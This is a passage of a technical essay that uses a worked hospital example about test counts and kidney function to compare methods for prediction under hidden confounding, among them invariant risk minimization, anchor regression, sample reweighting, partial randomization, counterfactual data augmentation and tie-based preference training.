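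A small experiment would distinguish the two models. If the hospital set the test count at random for 100 patients and regressed Y on M and S, the true coefficient on S would be 0 in the noisy-cuff model and 0.4 in the harmful-test model, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.07. Without such an experiment, the hospital needs other new data or an assumption that rules out one of the models.

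### Looking for relationships that stay the same

A second environment can provide extra data. Suppose the old records come from two wards of equal size. In ward A, the correlation between C and S is 0.8. In ward B, the staff pay less attention to severity and the correlation is 0.4, though S still has a variance of 1.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the features to see whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error variance in every environment. It returns the features that belong to every subset that passes. The method assumes that the environments don't change the equation for Y and that the analyst has recorded all of Y's direct causes. Under these assumptions, the set of direct causes passes, so every feature the method returns is a direct cause, apart from errors in the statistical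 tests.

When blood pressure is measured exactly, the subsets {C} and {C, S} both pass, and {S} fails because its coefficient is 0.8 in one ward and 0.4 in the other. The empty subset also passes, because the wards differ only in how staff order tests, which doesn't affect the kidneys, so Y has the same distribution in both. The method returns only the features that appear in every passing subset, so here it returns nothing. If ward B's patients are also sicker, the average of Y differs between the wards, the empty subset fails, and the method correctly returns C.

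The method fails when the cuffs are noisy. If severity differs between the wards, M then captures only part of the difference, so the regression on M has a different constant in each ward, and no subset of features gives the same regression across wards. The same happens when the cuffs are exact but severity also harms the kidneys directly.

Invariant risk minimization looks for a single predictor instead of a set of causes. It requires a representation of the inputs on which the same final step is optimal in every environment. That problem is hard to solve directly, so researchers usually use a version called IRMv1, which Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe. For a predictor f, it minimizes

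the sum over environments of R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(wf) at w = 1)²

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would improve them. For squared error, it is zero when the average of f × (Y − f) is zero.

If the hospital records only S, the best weight on S is 0.8 in ward A and 0.4 in ward B, so a large enough penalty drives the weight to zero. The predictor then predicts the average loss for everyone and has an error of 1.25 after the cut. Least squares on the pooled wards would give a weight of 0.6 and an error of 1.61.

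The noisy cuffs produce a less welcome result. For the formula mM + sS, the penalty is zero in a ward with correlation ρ if

m + sρ = 1.36m² + s² + 2msρ

This can hold at two values of ρ only if s is 0 or m is ½. Setting s to 0 gives 0.74M, with an error of about 0.515 in both wards. Setting m to ½ gives s = 0.4, which is the original formula, with an error of 0.43 in ward A and 0.59 in ward B. The original formula has a slightly lower average error, 0.51, so invariant risk minimization keeps the test count even with an enormous penalty. The error after the cut is then 0.75.

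More wards of this kind would not help, because the original formula satisfies the equation at every ρ. A ward with a different variance of S would help. If ward B's staff respond half as strongly to severity, the variance of S falls to 0.4, the original formula's penalty is no longer zero, and 0.74M becomes the best choice. Having several environments therefore helps only if they differ in a way that exposes the particular feature.

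When severity harms the kidneys directly and the blood pressure cuffs are exact, the method drops S and keeps the term 1.89C. It therefore protects against a change in the testing rule, but not against a treatment that controls blood pressure.

### A test on text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on three text tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which topic a news article was about, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance. They inserted words into the texts as artificial shortcuts. In the version with a hidden confounder, a random binary variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word did not match the hidden variable in 1% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and all cases in the test.

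For this version, the table gives the accuracy of ordinary and invariant training in percent.

| Task | Ordinary, same distribution | Invariant, same distribution | Ordinary, word reversed | Invariant, word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| News topics | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Film genres | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |

Grunenwald and colleagues also created shortcuts in two other ways, by making the word depend on the label and by selecting which texts to include. Across all nine combinations, invariant training gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 when it didn't. A hospital that expects its testing rule to stay in place would therefore do better without invariant training.

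The experiment tested the method under favourable conditions. The hidden variable influenced the label in the same way everywhere, and only the reliability of the inserted word varied. When the two training environments were identical, invariant training became the same as ordinary training. Earlier studies that Grunenwald and colleagues cite found little or no benefit when the environments were natural ones, such as genres of text. The new study also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so it didn't test how the method behaves when the whole network is trained.

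The strength of the penalty matters too. In film reviews where actors' names were the shortcut, a penalty of 10 raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty of 100 made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression also uses environments, but it looks only at the average error in each one. It minimizes

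mean squared error + (γ − 1) × average over patients of (mean error in the patient's environment)²

Anchor regression with γ = 1 is least squares. A larger γ penalizes the formula more heavily for being wrong on average in any environment. In general, the anchor can be any recorded variable that describes differences between cases, such as the year of admission. The method's guarantee assumes linear equations and covers the worst case over shifts in the same directions as those between the training environments, but larger, with γ setting how much larger.

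C, S and Y each have the same average in both wards described so far, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the same formula as least squares. It can't detect a change in a correlation. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.8 in both wards, but staff order half a standard deviation more tests than average for everyone in ward A and half a standard deviation fewer in ward B. The results below are for noisy cuffs, with S having a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 after the cut.

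| γ | Weight on M | Weight on S | Training error | Error after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Very large | 0.74 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Anchor regression works well here. The difference between the wards shows that more tests don't mean more kidney damage, and the penalty makes the formula reflect that.

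But if the wards differ in severity instead, the same method makes the formula rely more on the test count. Sicker patients have larger values of M, S and Y, and 0.5M + 0.4S slightly underestimates their loss. To remove this underestimate, the weights have to add up to 1, and the best such weights are 0.53 on M and 0.47 on S. The prediction error is then 0.44 whatever the average severity, but after the cut it rises to 0.80, compared with 0.75 for least squares. Anchor regression protects against the kind of difference found among the training environments, which may not be the kind that occurs later.

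The largest medical test so far is in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The paper's motivating example resembles the test count. Doctors give very ill patients drugs that raise blood pressure, so the use of these drugs is correlated with death, and the correlation depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

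One of their tasks was to predict the level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They trained on several databases and tested on another. With γ above 1, a version based on decision trees lowered the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and by about 3% on the records of a Chinese children's hospital, the least familiar of the nine databases. The linear version lowered it by 1% to 3% on three databases.

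These gains look small, but some databases have patients who are harder to predict, and no method can remove that difference. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. On some databases, the hospital would need about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the ordinary one.

The gains also depend on choosing a good γ before seeing any outcomes from the new hospital. Leaving out one training database at a time usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unfamiliar databases. Increasing the ordinary penalty on the weights tenfold lowered the best γ for the linear model by a factor of about ten. The researchers know of no explanation for this.

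### Reweighting patients to remove the correlation

With data from a single environment, an analyst can weight the training cases so that the features become uncorrelated. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. DWR chooses weights that bring the covariance of every pair of features as close to zero as possible. SRDO shuffles each column separately to create data with independent features, then trains a classifier to tell the shuffled cases from the real ones. The classifier's output determines each real case's weight.

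This approach needs no extra data, but it assumes that the coming change is a covariate shift. With noisy cuffs that assumption is false, and reweighting leaves the formula at 0.5M + 0.4S. If the cuffs are exact and the model has the right form, least squares already gives S no weight. Reweighting therefore helps mainly when the formula has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Yu and colleagues make the model slightly wrong in their simulations because otherwise the ordinary fit would be good enough.

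Even then, the type of dependence the weights remove can matter. When staff order most tests for patients at both extremes of severity and kidney loss is a curved function of C, the straight line gives S a weight of 0.2 although C and S are uncorrelated. DWR would have no covariance to remove and would leave S's weight unchanged. SRDO could remove it, since its target is full independence.

The price is a smaller effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted patients that would give estimates of similar precision. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a patient's weight. For two Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the ideal weights leave a share of

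√(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

of the original sample. This is 71% at a correlation of 0.4 and 26% at 0.49, and it reaches zero at 0.5, well below the hospital's correlation of 0.8.

Yu and colleagues ran simulations in which the causal features were strongly correlated. With 1,000 training cases, the average error across test environments was 0.393 for least squares and 0.600 for DWR. Averaging ten sets of DWR weights from different random starting points reduced DWR's error to 0.507. With 15,000 cases, the errors were 0.382 for least squares, 0.391 for DWR and 0.375 for DWR with averaging. The best method, which combined averaged weights with feature selection, had an error of 0.340.

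### Randomizing some of the training data

The hospital can weaken the correlation by intervening on the patients instead of changing the weights. If it assigns the test count at random for a share β of its training patients and pools them with the rest, the correlation between C and S falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − β). With noisy cuffs and unlimited data, the pooled formula changes as follows.

| Share randomized | Weight on S | Error after the cut |
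|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.51 |

A few exceptions to the old rule were enough to determine how the regression divided the weight between two otherwise identical features, because no other data showed how to divide it. With noisy cuffs, however, S helps predict the outcome for the other 99% of patients, so they affect the fitted weights more than the randomized 1% do.

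It is therefore better to fit the formula to the randomized patients alone. If the hospital randomizes 100 of its 10,000 patients, a formula fitted to those 100 would have an average error of about 0.525 after the cut, compared with about 0.74 for one fitted to all 10,000.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) finds the same pattern in a linear model with a different graph. The model predicts a variable A from noisy measurements of A and of its effect, B, and some of the training data come from interventions on B. The weight on the measurement of B has as factors 1 − β, where β is the fraction of the training data that is interventional, and the variance of the noise in the measurement of A. This weight is therefore zero if all the training data are interventional or if A is measured without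 noise.

Their remedy, RepLIn, penalizes a network when the features it learns for A and B depend on each other in the interventional cases, where A and B themselves are independent. They tested it on artificial data in which B was much easier to read from the input than A. With 1% interventional data, ordinary training predicted A correctly in 60% of interventional test cases, the same as always guessing the more common value. Sampling interventional cases more often during training raised this to 70%, and adding the penalty raised it to 78%. With 50% interventional data, ordinary training reached 77%, and RepLIn with the more frequent sampling reached 88%. The method needs data from real interventions, and the analyst must know which variable each one changed.

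### Creating the missing combinations

When experiments aren't possible, researchers sometimes construct the missing cases. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A self-driving car may encounter heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night, because people are more active during the day. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other, but an agent can learn to treat them as one signal and then fail in heavy traffic at night.

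One study used eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks in which a hidden common cause made features correlate. When the correlation changed, a standard agent earned between 8% and 81% of its normal reward. Training with small random disturbances usually didn't help, because adding a little noise to a busy daytime road never produces a busy road in the dark.

Ding and colleagues' method replaces one component of a situation, such as brightness, with the value from another situation that differs a lot in brightness but is otherwise similar. A learned model then predicts what would happen next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and constructed cases. The agent earned between 61% and 104% of the standard agent's normal reward after the change, and at least 92% without the change. The swap assumes that the exchanged component can vary independently of the rest, and Ding and colleagues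 acknowledge that it can also break real causal relationships. Performance fell both with and without the change when more than about 80% of the data were constructed.

The same problem can arise in language models, which developers often train on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In these pairs, an irrelevant property such as length can be correlated with quality. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimization, a standard method for such training, using a model with core features, which determine people's preferences, and spurious features, which don't. They describe how training can make the model rely on a spurious feature, either because preferred answers have more of it on average or because it is correlated with the core features. They don't specify where the correlation comes from, so a hidden common cause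 is only one possibility.

Moya and colleagues stress that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited data. As in the hospital example, correlation alone isn't enough to cause this. If people's choices exactly followed the assumed model, with only the core features in it, the training loss would be lowest when the spurious features had no weight. Reliance that persists with unlimited data therefore suggests that choices depart from that model in some way, such as through a core feature that the inputs represent only roughly.

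The remedy is to train on ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with the winner of each pair picked at random. Moya and colleagues choose the ties on which the model has the strongest preference, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model has no preference between the two answers. They tested this on a small Llama model that recommended hotels, where seven irrelevant fields were correlated with quality in training and the correlation was reversed in the test. Adding 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, with emojis as the irrelevant feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

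Ties require someone to know how to change the irrelevant feature without changing the answer's quality, which is easy with emojis and harder with tone. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead uses synthetic pairs to cancel the average style difference between preferred and rejected answers. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't remove the reliance on style that comes from its correlation with facts, and it limits the amount of training to keep that reliance small.

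### Using a proxy to recover the hidden cause

The methods so far try to stop the formula from using S. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a proxy during training to learn about the hidden cause. It assumes that the hidden cause has a few distinct values and its distribution changes while all the links stay the same.

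Suppose severity is either mild or severe and affects both blood pressure and the kidneys directly. The hospital would use the test count as the proxy, sorted into a few ranges, and the method would work as follows:

1. Learn the probability that a patient is severe given the other records, by finding hidden classes that explain how those records predict the test count.
2. Train a separate predictor, or expert, for each class, and average their predictions using those probabilities.
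3. For a new group of patients, estimate the share who are severe, and adjust each patient's probability accordingly.

Suppose 20% of the earlier patients were severe and 60% of the new ones are. Records that used to imply a 50% chance of severe infection now imply a chance of about 86%, so the prediction gives more weight to the expert for severe cases.

The method doesn't need a test count for new patients, so a new testing rule can't affect its predictions unless the hospital also includes the count among the ordinary inputs. It would also give wrong answers if the way severity affects blood pressure changed, because the method adjusts only for changes in the mix of patients.

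Prashant and colleagues need several assumptions to recover the hidden classes from one proxy. Within each class, the proxy must be independent of the other inputs. The proxy must take at least as many values as there are classes, and its distributions across classes must be linearly independent. Every class in the new data must also occur in the training data.

They also need a condition that they call weak overlap. For each class, some possible set of records must make that class more likely than not, with a probability of at least η, where η is above ½. The error in the recovered probabilities is then at most of order

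(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This bound is 0.125 at η = 0.9, but 2 at η = 0.6, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative features grows, so the condition is more likely to hold for images or long medical records than for a single blood pressure reading. Causal inference often needs the opposite, that no set of records identifies a class with near certainty.

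### When ridge regression reduces confounding

A penalty on the weights can make a formula rely on the non-causal feature. But *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) shows that ridge regression, which uses such a penalty, can also bring the coefficients closer to the true causal effects, even with unlimited data. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern errors in different directions.

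Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the part of the least-squares weights along each principal direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of the features in that direction. In the hospital, v is 1.8 for the shared part of the weights, along (1, 1), and 0.2 for the difference part, along (1, −1). A penalty of 0.2 keeps 90% of the shared part and 50% of the difference part, which is why it turned the weights (1, 0) into (0.7, 0.2).

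If the true effects of C and S are 1 and 0, this is harmful, because the difference part was correct and it alone kept the weight on S at zero. What remains lies mostly along the high-variance direction, which gives both features weight. But suppose the true effects are ½ and ½, and a hidden confounder added ½ to the coefficient on C and subtracted ½ from the coefficient on S. The least-squares weights are again (1, 0), and the difference part is now the error. Ridge regression shrinks it, which reduces the squared distance between the weights and the true effects from 0.5 to 0.13.

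Janzing assumes that many independent hidden sources affect the features and the outcome through random coefficients. The resulting errors in the weights have the same distribution as the errors from a limited sample, and both are largest along low-variance directions. A penalty that reduces overfitting therefore also reduces the errors from confounding.

The hospital's confounder violates this assumption. When severity harms the kidneys directly, it adds about 0.5 to both coefficients, which is entirely along the high-variance direction. A ridge penalty of 0.2 would change the weights from (1.50, 0.50) to (1.15, 0.65), increasing the weight on the test count.

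*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* describes the Trim transform, a remedy for errors in high-variance directions. The method limits the data's variation along those directions, then fits a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It assumes that there are many features, that the hidden cause affects a large share of them, and that only a few affect the outcome. It would not help the hospital, because the transform doesn't change the least-squares result when there are fewer features than patients and no penalty.

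The hospital also can't choose a penalty against confounding by testing on held-out patients from the old environment. With unlimited data, the best penalty for that test is zero, because least squares already gives the best linear predictions there. Janzing estimates the strength of the confounding and then chooses the penalty that shrinks the coefficient vector to the length implied by that estimate. In simulations with 30 features, this gave coefficients much closer to the true ones than cross-validation did. In data from an optical device with a known confounder, it clearly improved three of the nine cases that left room for improvement and made none worse.

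### Detecting a confounder in one dataset

The strength of confounding cannot be estimated from one set of records without further assumptions, as the example of the two models illustrates. The method of Janzing and Schölkopf assumes that the true causal effects have no special relationship to the directions in which the features vary. With many features, the effects should then be spread evenly over the high-variance and low-variance directions. A hidden common cause of the features and the outcome usually disturbs this pattern, and the size of the disturbance is used to estimate the strength of the confounding. The method also assumes linear equations and a single confounder.

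The records in the noisy-cuff model happen to look exactly like one of their textbook cases, in which a hidden common cause drives the features and the outcome, and the features don't affect the outcome. The true fall in pressure acts statistically as that common cause, although it doesn't cause S (severity causes both). Given the true fall, M, S and Y are independent of one another, and M and S each have a remaining variance of 0.36. The highest-variance direction is therefore (1, 0.8). The least-squares weights, 0.5 and 0.4, point in exactly that direction, which would be a coincidence in the harmful-test model.

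With only two features, this alignment isn't very surprising, since a random direction falls within 10 degrees of any given line one time in nine. The result also depends on the units. If the hospital recorded the test count in units that made its standard deviation 10, the weights would lie close to the low-variance direction instead. Janzing notes that rescaling every feature to the same variance is the obvious choice when units differ, but that it can also ruin the method.

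Other methods use the shape of the distributions. If the relationships are linear but the variables are not Gaussian, a regression with a hidden confounder usually leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features but still depend on them. An analyst can test for this dependence. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated errors are always independent of the features, so the test can't detect the confounder.
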